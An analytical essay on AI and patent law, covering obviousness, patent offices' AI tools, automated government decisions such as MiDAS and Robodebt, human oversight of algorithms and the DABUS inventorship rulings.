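Ryan Abbott, a law professor who later led Thaler's legal campaign, thinks the greater threat to patents comes from the standard for obviousness. In *Everything Is Obvious* (2019), he points out that the law has always judged obviousness by what a skilled person would find obvious with the ordinary tools of the field, such as a slide rule for a chemist in 1950 or a computer for one in 2000. Once chemists routinely use machines that invent, he argues, the law must assume the skilled chemist has one too, and whatever the machine would readily find becomes obvious. He expects the machines to find more as they improve, until hardly anything is left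 to patent.

In 1995, a chemist who found the battery coating after two years of testing ceramics by hand would have had a good claim to a patent. But if by 2030 every battery laboratory runs a program that screens ten thousand materials over a weekend and ranks this ceramic third, the coating would be obvious on Abbott's view, even if no chemist would have thought of it unaided. He wants courts to ask whether a standard machine could reproduce the invention with reasonable ease, because it makes little sense to ask what a machine finds surprising.

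Abbott isn't especially alarmed by the prospect, because patents exist to encourage invention, and if machines make invention cheap, society can manage with fewer patents. That seems right for the cost of coming up with an idea, but much less so for the cost of proving that it works. Somebody still has to pay for years of clinical trials on a drug that a machine may have found in a weekend.

Abbott's test probably doesn't conflict with the statute's provision that the manner in which an invention was made shall not negate its patentability. The provision could be read as protecting whatever an inventor finds with a machine, but it concerns how the particular inventor reached the result, while Abbott's test concerns what anybody in the field could have done.

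The practical objections are harder to answer. A court in 2036 would have to establish what a standard machine of 2030 would have produced, perhaps after its maker had withdrawn it. Someone would have to write the question for the machine, and a person who already knows the answer can easily write a question that leads to it. The machine may also produce different answers each time, so the court would have to decide whether the coating is obvious if it appears in four runs out of a hundred.

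Abbott's slogan also tends to obscure a limit in present law. According to Perritt, the US office's examples consistently concern whether a skilled person would have had a "reasonable expectation of success". A long ranked list of candidates doesn't create that expectation by itself. If someone had to build the cell and run it for six months before anyone could tell whether the third ceramic on the list would last, the coating may remain patentable however the chemist found it. Abbott's conclusion therefore depends on machines that can reliably predict which candidates will work as well as propose them, and fields will reach that point at very different times.

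Lim (2019), in *AI & IP*, fears roughly the reverse, that too many patents will be granted rather than too few. As long as applicants don't have to disclose what part AI played, they can use it to search for inventions and still be judged by what a human would find obvious. The two fears are more compatible than they seem, because a court can raise the standard only if it knows that inventing machines are routine in a field, and applicants have no reason to volunteer that information. In 2024 the patent office asked whether the "person" of ordinary skill must be human and how AI tools affect that person's abilities. Some respondents accepted treating AI as another tool of the trade, provided that people in the field actually used it.

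### Software on the examiner's side

Patent offices have responded to the ease of drafting applications by making searches easier too. A keyword search for "ceramic layer on an electrode" may miss a patent on an "alumina film" covering an "anode". Newer tools convert each document into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then find the documents whose lists are closest to that of the search text. Examiners at the US office used one such AI tool almost 850,000 times between March 2024 and February 2025, an official told Washington Technology (*USPTO touts success in AI applications*, 2025). That count shows heavy use, but not whether examiners found better prior art.

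In October 2025 the office announced its automated search pilot, which gives applicants a search report before an examiner opens the file. The software reads the claims, description, abstract and technical classification, and lists up to ten earlier documents, according to Mondaq's *USPTO’s AI-Based Search Tools Send Warning To Patent Applicants*. A company that sees an eight-nanometre coating on the list can narrow its claim at once instead of waiting a year and a half for an examiner to object. The software makes no legal decisions. The article warns, though, that faster searches may not speed up patents, because better prior art gives applicants and examiners more to argue about.

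The US patent office has adopted generative AI, which writes text, more slowly. At an information session on 29 April 2026, officials said that ordinary examiners could not yet use it for official examination, according to Mondaq's *USPTO Plans For AI Implementation*. The office was testing a system with supervisors first. The system might eventually interpret claims, match them to earlier documents and help analyse novelty and obviousness. It would produce editable drafts with links to the sources and an indication of confidence. Examiners would remain the authors and make the final decisions.

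Five months later, the office's chief information officer said that an AI tool had summarised more than 100,000 applications for examiners and that the office was interested in software to draft office actions, the letters in which an examiner accepts or rejects claims (FedScoop's *USPTO has over 20 AI capabilities with more coming, CIO says*). "The examiner leads, and AI is a supportive assistant," she said. In a process sketched in slides from a USPTO session, the examiner would enter an analysis and a brief description of the relevant prior art, and the software would turn them into a complete office action. For some objections, such as unclear claims, the software would itself analyse the application.

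In October 2026 Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, said that AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps without waiting for instructions, could shorten the review to one year, "because you can pick up the phone and have conversations" (Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*). On this account, the agents take over routine work and examiners spend the time they save talking to applicants. But the office could just as easily fill that time with more applications. The examiners' union and former officials have already told GAO that the office's efforts to reduce the backlog might not be sustainable.

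USPTO's *Head of the class* reports that all trademark staff, including examining attorneys, had access to the office's language model by July, and that a separate tool that sorts applications into categories had analysed 250,000 of them. Sorting is a sensible place to start, because a person can correct a wrong category later and nobody loses a right in the meantime.

The European Patent Office also uses AI to classify applications and to find and rank earlier documents, and it offers an assistant that uses the office's legal texts to answer questions. China's patent office began using a new "intelligent" examination and search system in 2023. Neither office lets software grant or refuse patents.

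Rules on who signs differ in how firmly they keep decisions with human examiners. In the US office, a senior colleague with signing authority must sign a junior examiner's letters. In Europe, the treaty assigns each application to a division of three technically qualified examiners. The European rules require the responsible employee's name and signature on decisions and letters, but they let the office omit the name when a computer produces the document automatically. This exception was presumably meant for documents such as reminders and receipts. The office's appeal boards have insisted that the examiners appointed to an application make the decision on it, which is a stronger safeguard than the signature. In China, too, an examiner makes the decision in the office's name.

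An examiner's signature is a useful check only if she has read the draft carefully. An examiner with a quota and a plausible draft is an obvious candidate for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one should have rejected it, so the quality of the drafts matters.

Researchers have tested language models on examiners' own cases. In *Can AI Examine Novelty of Patents?*, Hayato Ikoma and Teruko Mitamura (2025) gave models a claim and the earlier document an examiner had compared it with, and asked whether the claim was new. Models that wrote out an answer were reasonably accurate, and their explanations helped readers see how the two documents were related. Models that only classified claims as new or not new struggled. In *PANORAMA*, Hyunseung Lim and colleagues (2025) used 8,143 American examination records and divided patent examination into stages. The models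 were fairly good at finding relevant documents and the right paragraphs in them, but struggled to judge whether a claim was new and non-obvious.

That pattern would support the offices' current practice of using software to search and people to judge. But I wouldn't base a permanent rule on it. Language models have improved a great deal since those tests, and their weakness at judging may already be shrinking. The tests also use the examiner's decision as the correct answer, and examiners make mistakes, which is why courts and appeal boards spend so much time on patents that should never have been issued.

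Correcting mistakes after a patent is granted matters more if examination speeds up. John Squires, the director of the US patent office, told Congress in March 2026 that AI tools would become "our examiners' superpowers". At the same hearing he defended limits on repeated challenges to granted patents, which critics said could let weak patents stand (IANS's *AI to power patent system overhaul*). He is right that owners need certainty at some stage. But an office learning to examine with new software will make new kinds of error, so this seems an awkward time to make errors harder to undo.

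### Has the flood arrived?

The totals show no clear surge in patent applications from mass-produced inventions. Perritt gives 457,500 new American applications for fiscal 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and IANS gives over 475,000 for fiscal 2025. If both figures count the same thing, filings grew by about 4 percent in three years. GAO's figure of 527,000 for fiscal 2024 evidently includes more kinds of application, so the lower figure for 2025 does not indicate a fall. The European office received about 199,000 applications in both 2023 and 2024. Worldwide, the World Intellectual Property Organization counted about 3.7 million in 2024, nearly 5 percent more than the year before. That growth is brisk, but much of it came from China, where filings were rising quickly long before language models were available.

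A flood of applications does not explain most of the growth in the American backlog. It was last under 599,000 in 2020, according to GAO, and then rose far more steeply than filings did, peaking in January 2025. A backlog can grow even when filings hardly change if the office examines fewer applications than it receives, and the office had trouble keeping examiners. The backlog has since shrunk. USPTO counted 776,995 unexamined applications on 6 April 2026, and GAO's figure for August was lower still.

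Waiting times have not yet fallen. Legal Reader puts the average wait for a first reply at 22.6 months in fiscal 2025, nearly three months longer than the year before. Part of the reason may be that the average covers the cases that leave the queue, so it rises while an office clears its oldest cases first.

Published inventions in generative AI roughly doubled from 18,862 in 2024 to 37,808 in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Global AI Patent Surge*. These are patent filings about generative AI, and most of them may well be the work of people. Still, the Japanese company SoftBank accounts for nearly 3,000 such inventions, virtually all filed in 2023. Its founder, Masayoshi Son, told shareholders that year that he talked to ChatGPT every day and had come up with some 600 inventions within months. No other case comes as close to what Perritt feared, though this one involved a rich founder with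 a large legal budget.

Subsidies, not language models, caused a flood of patent filings in China. Local governments paid subsidies for patents, and the national patent office classed hundreds of thousands of the resulting filings each year as abnormal. The office's rules that took effect in January 2024 class as abnormal any application whose content is mainly generated at random by computer technology. This is a sensible precaution, but it catches the crude methods of All Prior Art more easily than a fluent draft from a language model. China's experience also supports the worked example above, since people filed in bulk when they had a financial incentive.

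AI could be writing a growing share of patent applications without changing the totals, if lawyers file the same number as before. Most applications also stay secret for about 18 months, so outsiders have seen few of those that lawyers drafted with the tools of 2026. Millions of machine-written prior art texts exist, but no court appears to have struck down a patent because of one from Cloem or All Prior Art.

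Faster examination might even reduce the number of applications. Legal 500's *The Patent Office Is About To Take Away Your Most Valuable Free* (2026), an article by a practising lawyer, argues that companies have benefited from the long wait. While an application is pending, its owner can watch the market, see what competitors build and adjust the claims to match. If the office answers within a year or two, a company has to know what it wants when it files, and filing widely in the hope that something will turn out to matter becomes a poor strategy. I find this plausible for firms that pay $2,000 an application plus a lawyer's fees. Faster examination would do little to restrain somebody who pays $70 for a draft plus a small company's fees, and who is content to let the examiner determine which of the 10,000 ideas are any good.

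## From 2008: automated official decisions and the demand for a human decider

Patent offices have so far used software mainly to search and left the decision to an examiner. Welfare agencies in several American states went further in the 2000s and let programs determine who qualified for food stamps or for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The law professor Danielle Citron described what had gone wrong in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Her worst case was Colorado, where programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that were not in federal or state law. Newspapers reported that mistake in 2005, and the state took about two years to fix it.

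An American agency normally makes a general rule by publishing a draft and inviting comments. It then applies the rule to individuals, who can contest the result at a hearing. A programmer who turns policy into code can inadvertently change the rule and apply it to everyone at once, without either procedure. For example, federal regulations let households deduct telephone costs when they applied for food stamps, but Colorado's software did not count them. Nobody had voted or commented on that change, and a family that received too little would have seen only the final figure.

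Caseworkers in Colorado, California and Texas reviewed and finalised the computer's decisions, but vast numbers of wrong decisions still went out. Citron blames automation bias, and adds that people who think of themselves as data processors stop learning the rules they would need to catch a mistake. Her evidence also suggests another cause: Colorado's caseworkers noticed some of the errors but had no power to correct the program, so they typed in fictitious data to get round them.

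Citron also criticized how courts decide what procedure the government owes someone. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, courts weigh the cost of an extra safeguard against the interests at stake and the mistakes it would prevent. Having an expert examine the code costs far more than one child's medical cover, so the child would probably lose. But the same faulty rule may affect thousands of other children, and Citron wanted courts to consider those children too.

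She proposed that every system record the facts and rules behind each decision, so people could learn why they had lost. Hearing officers would receive training about automation bias and would explain in writing why they relied on a computer's answer. Agencies would publish the code, let the public comment on the design, and test the program on invented cases written by independent experts. She was willing to automate decisions where consistency mattered more than discretion, but not those where people could plead unusual circumstances. Testing seems the most valuable proposal, because it can catch a wrong rule before it harms anyone. Colorado had tried its system for only twenty days, in a few counties.

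### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency was short of money when it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide fraud cases in October 2013. State unemployment had peaked at 15.3 percent after the 2008 crisis, and by 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to STPP (2024), a technology policy programme at the University of Michigan.

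The program compared what claimants and employers had reported. When the reports disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer used. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the program recorded a finding of fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds. MiDAS also searched six years of old claims, so a letter might concern a job the person had left long before.

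Officially, the agency decided whether a person had committed fraud, which means deciding whether she had lied on purpose, but the program treated a failure to respond as proof that she had. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024) reported that the state later acknowledged it had failed to have a human double-check the results.

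The state admitted an error rate of 93 percent for findings that no human had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. By then it had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings were false. The state auditor found that 92 percent of appealed fraud findings were not upheld (Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017)). Appeals alone would be weak evidence, since innocent people have more reason to appeal, but the state's own review found a similar rate. The auditor also found that the agency's notices had been inadequate, which kept people from appealing in time.

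Claimants sued in 2015, and the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could recover money. That October, the state agreed to pay $20 million. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, only people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015 qualified, about 8,100 of the roughly 40,000 whom the system had accused. The settlement averaged about $2,500 per eligible person before lawyers' fees.

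### Robodebt

Australia's version needed even less technology. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) explains that the Department of Human Services relied heavily on "income averaging" to try to recover benefits it had overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year.

Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in total, then stops working. She claims benefits for the other half and truthfully reports no earnings. The tax office has only the yearly total. The department's program divided such totals by 26, which gives her A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she had no job. She would therefore appear to have A$13,000 in unreported earnings and to owe some of her benefits back. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the official inquiry, pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that steady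 earnings were unlikely for students and the many people without standard full-time jobs.

Officials had previously done more to check such discrepancies, for instance by asking employers for records. Robodebt moved that work to the people who received the letters, who might need payslips from five years earlier. The law still made the department responsible for establishing the debt, but in practice the department relied on an income average unless the person could disprove it.

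Many people won at an appeals tribunal, which rejected income averaging in their cases, but the scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each ruling settled an individual debt and did not bind the department in later cases. The right to reach a human decider therefore helped the people who used it but did not stop the program from sending letters to others.

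The government abandoned debts based solely on averaging in November 2019, and the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful around the same time. The report *Accountability and justice* estimates that the department raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. A later government statement put the number of victims at more than 500,000. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced the averaged debts to zero.

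The royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called averaging a "patently unreliable methodology" in the preface to her 2023 report, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprinted. Emily Bender's objection that talk of AI taking over hides the people who put it to use fits Robodebt well. Ministers and officials chose the method and kept it for three years after heavy public criticism. The computer made a bad method cheap enough for the department to apply to hundreds of thousands of people.

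### A risk score and a judge

Eric Loomis's case is harder because a human judge decided it. Wisconsin prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a background report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten. It uses an interview and the criminal file to compare the defendant with a group of similar people. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three scales.

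The report warned that these scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation, citing the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment. The two sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision.

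In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not challenge a formula that its maker kept secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence, reasoning that he could check the answers that went into the score and dispute the score with other evidence. But the court barred judges from letting the score determine whether someone can safely live under supervision in the community, and required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. It also required each report to carry written cautions, including that the formula is secret, that scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that some studies suggest the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.

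Formally, then, the judge made the decision, and perhaps he did in practice too. He said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the justices accepted this. Nobody can test that claim, and the judge himself may not know how a high score affected his reading of the rest of the file. Chief Justice Roggensack agreed with the result but wrote separately to clarify that judges may consider COMPAS without relying on it, a distinction that is hard to observe in court.

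A pattern across many cases would be better evidence. Wisconsin's corrections department predicts that its staff will disagree with a risk score in about 10 percent of cases, because of circumstances the program doesn't take into account. If a court or an office hardly ever departs from the scores over thousands of cases, that should raise doubts about who is deciding, whatever each official sincerely believes. But close agreement would not prove that the officials had stopped thinking, because they and the program use much of the same information.

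### Europe's right to a human decision

A 1978 French law forbade courts to base a decision on an automated profile of someone's personality. The EU adopted a broader rule in 1995, but it had little practical effect. Its replacement, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. If the decision relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome.

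Because of the word "solely", an organisation might escape the rule by having an employee click "approve". EU data protection authorities have said that the human review must be meaningful and that the reviewer must consider other factors. But Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that the law offers no guidance on how to judge the quality of that review.

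The EU's Court of Justice addressed part of this problem in December 2023. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA would not tell her in detail how it had calculated the score, and said the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in her legal protection, because SCHUFA denied making the decision and the bank did not know how the score was calculated.

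Asking how much influence the score had is a better test than asking whether a human took part. A bank's records could show that it refused nearly everyone below a certain score. SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, so it is less clear how far the ruling applies when one agency both runs the program and employs the official who signs the decision.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include software that assesses benefit claims or creditworthiness. Under Article 14, the maker must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, review its output, correct or refuse it, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Colorado's caseworkers had the competence to see errors but not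 the authority to fix them. The Act does not reserve these decisions for people, and it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

Most of these duties would have applied from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even once they apply, they may not cover a scheme like Robodebt, because the Act's preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A program that divides a salary by 26 would probably be excluded. Article 22 is older and vaguer but has no such exclusion, so it might well protect the student better.

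### Huq's objection

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq (2020) considered four possible justifications for such a right. People might make fewer mistakes than machines. The person affected might need to take part and hear reasons. A machine's way of deciding might be defective because it sorts people into groups and does not reason about them. Using machines might also have wider effects, for instance on who holds power in society. He concluded that none of these supports a general right to a human decision.

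He argues that people and machines are already closely entangled. A person chooses what the program predicts and which data it learns from, so people always take part and the dispute is about when. Human minds can't be inspected either. An official may give reasons that sound fine but have little to do with why she refused a claim.

Insisting on human judgment can also do harm. Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding dangerous water pipes. In 2018 the city dropped the tool under pressure from residents, went back to relying on human judgment, and found far fewer of the pipes.

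Huq would give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. In the statistical sense, a risk score is well calibrated if about 70 of every 100 people with a 70 percent score reoffend. Huq's right would also cover due process, privacy and equal treatment. He would not use machines where they have nothing suitable to predict, or where a decision calls for moral judgment.

That last exception narrows his disagreement with *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023), which rejects the argument that machines must be an improvement because people decide so badly. Solove and Matsumi think decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that such comparisons leave out. Much then depends on which decisions count as moral, which is easy to misjudge. Michigan, for example, treated fraud as a matter of matching records, when the question was whether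 somebody had meant to deceive.

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose an individual right, modelled on due process, to challenge an automated decision. This would help people whom a system gets wrong, which calibration can't do because it only measures how often the system is right about a group. But the remedy has limits, since individual wins didn't stop Robodebt. People seem to need both a way to contest their own case and someone with a duty to correct the rule.

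The right has recently lost support even among lawyers who share the worry behind it. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) considers reasons for Article 22 ranging from accuracy to dignity and concludes that the article "has failed on all counts". Adam-Prassl wants the law to foster human agency by additional means, because putting a human in the loop is no longer enough.

A human right may not need the single general justification that Huq looked for. Shany (2023) examines how new human rights have gained acceptance, and lists moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support as factors. But political support could fade. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that people may in time demand decisions by AI. If they did, the argument from accuracy would favour machines wherever they performed better, and supporters of human deciders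 would have to argue from legitimacy, as Weizenbaum did in 1976.

### Do overseers catch mistakes?

In 2022 Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty tools. He wanted agencies to prove, before using the software, that their overseers could do the job.

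Some of the evidence available to him was encouraging. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had caused the software to display some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could form their own view from the caller's account and other records.

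Later experiments have been less encouraging. In one that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2025, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow the advice of either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

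Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington ran a similar test that year, in which 528 people chose between job candidates of different races. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, they picked candidates from each group at equal rates. When the simulated AI strongly favoured one group, they followed it up to 90 percent of the time. Bias may be especially hard for a human decider to catch, because each choice can look reasonable alone and the pattern appears only over many decisions.

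Factual errors in AI advice can mislead even trained users, although such errors ought to be easier to notice. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and their diagnostic reasoning scored 73.3 percent on average, compared with 84.9 percent for the doctors who received sound advice. This counts against relying on training alone, and both Citron's proposals and Article 14 rely partly on training. However, the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the training helped.

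None of these experiments tested officials deciding real cases. Real officials might be more careful, or less careful if they had a quota to meet. An agency that automates its routine cases may also struggle to train future overseers if junior officials learn as little from working with AI as the junior patent lawyers did in the 2026 experiment.

### What a reviewer can do with 10,000 decisions

Suppose an agency's software decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 5 percent of them, or 500, wrong. If a human reviewer looks at every file and overturns 40 percent of the wrong decisions, she corrects 200 and leaves 300 in place.

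She will also make mistakes. If she wrongly reverses 1 percent of the 9,500 correct decisions, she adds 95 errors, for a total of 395. Overall, her review reduces errors by about a fifth, far less than one would expect from the phrase "a human checks every decision".

The value of human review depends heavily on how much time the reviewer has. Nevada planned to have AI recommend rulings on unemployment appeals, which a human referee would review and sign. The aim was to cut the process from three hours to five minutes, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025). The table is based on the assumptions that a reviewer catches 10 percent of wrong decisions in five minutes, 40 percent in half an hour and 80 percent in three hours, and that she works 1,500 hours a year and reverses 1 percent of correct decisions however long she takes. The catch rates are invented, but longer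 reviews probably catch more errors, since nobody can read a long hearing transcript in five minutes.

| Time per file | Original errors that survive | Total errors, with the reviewer's own | Full-time reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 5 minutes | 450 | 545 | 0.6 |
| 30 minutes | 300 | 395 | 3.3 |
| 3 hours | 100 | 195 | 20 |

On these assumptions, a five-minute review is worse than none because it corrects 50 decisions but spoils 95. It also lets the agency say that a human approved every decision. A three-hour review of each file works well, but it would use up most of the savings that led the agency to automate.

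If better software got only 1 percent of decisions wrong, the reviewer would see about 99 correct decisions for each wrong one and might well become less alert. Even if she caught only a tenth of the errors, 90 would remain, compared with 300 in the half-hour review of the weaker system. This supports Huq's view that the quality of the machine can matter more than the presence of a human. Even the five-minute arrangement is an improvement if officials working without software would have got 800 of the 10,000 claims wrong.

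An agency can also have its reviewers check fewer files more carefully. The 5,000 hours needed to review every file for half an hour would allow three hours on each of 1,667 files. If the agency could pick files that contained 60 percent of the errors, its reviewers would see 300 wrong decisions and correct 240 of them, 40 more than by reading everything quickly. But 200 errors would remain in the unopened files. The people affected would have to discover the mistakes themselves and appeal, which they can do only if they receive a notice from the agency explaining the decision.

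## From 2018: whether a machine can be an inventor

In October 2018 Stephen Thaler, who already held a patent on his Creativity Machine, applied to the British patent office for another on a food and drink container. Three weeks later he applied for one on a light that attracts attention in an emergency. He stated on both forms that he was not the inventor. When officials asked who was, he replied that a machine called DABUS had made both inventions by itself, and that he was entitled to the patents because he owned the machine. His British case ended with the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler (Appellant) v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks (Respondent)* (2023).

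DABUS stands for Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience. It pairs two neural networks, as the Creativity Machine did. The container has a fractal surface, with a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Thaler claims this surface helps the container insulate and stack.

Thaler could have avoided the dispute by naming himself. R&D World reported that he told the American patent office he had contributed nothing to the conception of either invention, so naming himself would be a materially false statement to the government. Ryan Abbott, the law professor who thinks inventing machines will make nearly everything obvious, ran the campaign without charging him. They also wanted a test case to establish that AI systems can invent and that the systems' owners can patent the results, which required inventions with no human inventor.

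Nobody has checked whether DABUS made these inventions alone. British officials had no way to verify Thaler's account, and American officials chose not to dispute it. The judges therefore ruled on what would follow if DABUS had invented the container alone, and their rulings are not evidence that it did.

### How the courts ruled

Thaler filed the American applications in July 2019. He signed the inventor's statement on behalf of DABUS, and a second document assigning its rights to himself. The patent office refused both applications, and he lost his appeal in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) at the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears American patent cases.

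Judge Leonard Stark wrote that the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", so the court did not need to ponder "metaphysical matters" such as the nature of invention. The Supreme Court had already held that "individual" in a statute means a human being unless Congress indicates otherwise. The Act also uses "himself or herself" for inventors, never "itself", and requires them to declare that they believe they are the original inventor. Thaler argued that patents on machine inventions would encourage innovation and disclosure, but the judges called this speculative and said it could not override the text. In April 2023 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

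The ruling is about one word, which Congress could change. The judges said they were not deciding whether people can patent what they invent with an AI system's help, which is the question that matters to most companies.

Thaler also lost unanimously in Britain, where the law is worded differently. The Patents Act 1977 defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention. A patent may go to the inventor, to someone with a prior claim such as the inventor's employer, or to a successor of either, "and to no other person". Each route starts with a human inventor, so Thaler had no one from whom he could derive a right.

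Stephen Thaler argued that he owned his machine's inventions under the doctrine of accession, by which the owner of a cow also owns her calf. The UK Supreme Court rejected this because the doctrine applies to tangible property, and an invention is not tangible. The difference matters because a patent on a container stops everyone else from making it, whereas a farmer who keeps a calf takes nothing from his neighbours.

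Thaler had persuaded one British judge, Lord Justice Birss in the Court of Appeal. Birss agreed that a machine cannot be an inventor, but he thought Thaler had met the Act's requirements for applicants by honestly stating whom he believed the inventor to be. He did not think it was the office's job to decide whether that statement was legally correct. The Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys supported his reasoning in the Supreme Court. The justices agreed that the Act requires little of applicants, since the office cannot investigate every claim, but they thought an applicant still had to name a person.

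In Australia, a Federal Court judge ruled for Thaler in 2021, reasoning that "inventor" can describe a thing that invents, much as "computer" once described a person and now describes a machine. The full court overturned that ruling in 2022 because it thought the Australian Act was written on the assumption that an invention comes from a human mind. Australia's High Court, unlike the British justices, did not take Thaler's account of DABUS at face value, according to IPwars' *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023). That scepticism seems reasonable, given that somebody built DABUS, chose what it learned from and picked these two ideas out of its output.

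The European Patent Office, Canada, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan also refused. South Africa granted a patent that names DABUS as the inventor, but its office does not examine the substance of applications, so the grant shows only that no official there objected. The grant is also of little use abroad. The US office often lets applicants rely on the filing date of an earlier foreign application, but not if that application names an AI system as the only inventor.

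Germany's Federal Patent Court accepted a compromise in which the form could name Thaler as the inventor and add that he "prompted the artificial intelligence DABUS to create the invention". Thaler disliked the wording. "They didn't ask me if that's the correct statement to make," he told R&D World, adding that DABUS does not work by prompting. Still, the German ruling was the only one to put both a human being and the machine's role on the same public form.

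In June 2025 Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court said an application could proceed if it named as the inventor a person who had, for instance, supplied the training data, influenced how the system processed it and recognised that the output was patentable. Thaler might qualify under that description. The British justices hinted at something similar when they wrote that the outcome "might well have been different" if he had claimed to be the inventor and called DABUS a highly sophisticated tool.

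### The American test

The DABUS cases were easy in one respect, because Thaler insisted that no person had contributed. A chemist who works with an AI system for six months will have contributed something, and the question under American law is then whether that contribution amounts to conception.

The inventor's idea must be definite and complete. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr* (1994), the Federal Circuit distinguished "a particular solution to the problem at hand" from a general goal or research plan. A researcher who wants a coating that stops electrodes wearing out has only a goal until she settles on a solution, such as a layer of alumina two to five nanometres thick. The idea must also be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research. The inventor must be able to describe it precisely, because otherwise she could not later prove that she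 had it.

Building and testing an invention, which lawyers call reduction to practice, does not normally make someone an inventor, so a technician who coats the electrode to the chemist's recipe is not one. But in unpredictable fields such as chemistry, nobody may be able to form a definite idea of a compound until an experiment succeeds, and courts then treat conception and reduction to practice as happening together. In one case, the court held that an inventor's hope that altered yeast would produce particles of a certain size was not conception. This exception could matter a great deal with AI, because a system may propose a hundred compounds when there is no good reason to expect any particular one to work, and the person who tests them may be the first to know which ones do.

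In February 2024, on President Biden's orders, the patent office explained how it would apply these rules. The USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) accepted that an AI system can do things that would make a person an inventor. To decide how much the human user must have done, the office used the test for joint inventors from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998). Each inventor must contribute significantly to the invention's conception or reduction to practice, make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality when measured against the whole invention, and do more than explain well-known ideas to the real inventors.

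Under this test the chemist was in the position of someone with a very able colleague whom she could not name. She did not need to have thought of everything, provided that her share of each claim was significant. The office added some principles for judging that share:

- Posing a problem to the system is not enough, but the way she constructs a prompt to draw out a particular solution could be.
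- Recognising that an output is valuable does not necessarily make her an inventor, especially if its value would be apparent to anyone in the field. Changing the output significantly might, and so might a successful experiment.
- Someone who designs or trains a system to solve a specific problem could be an inventor of what it finds.
- Merely owning or overseeing a system does not make anyone an inventor.

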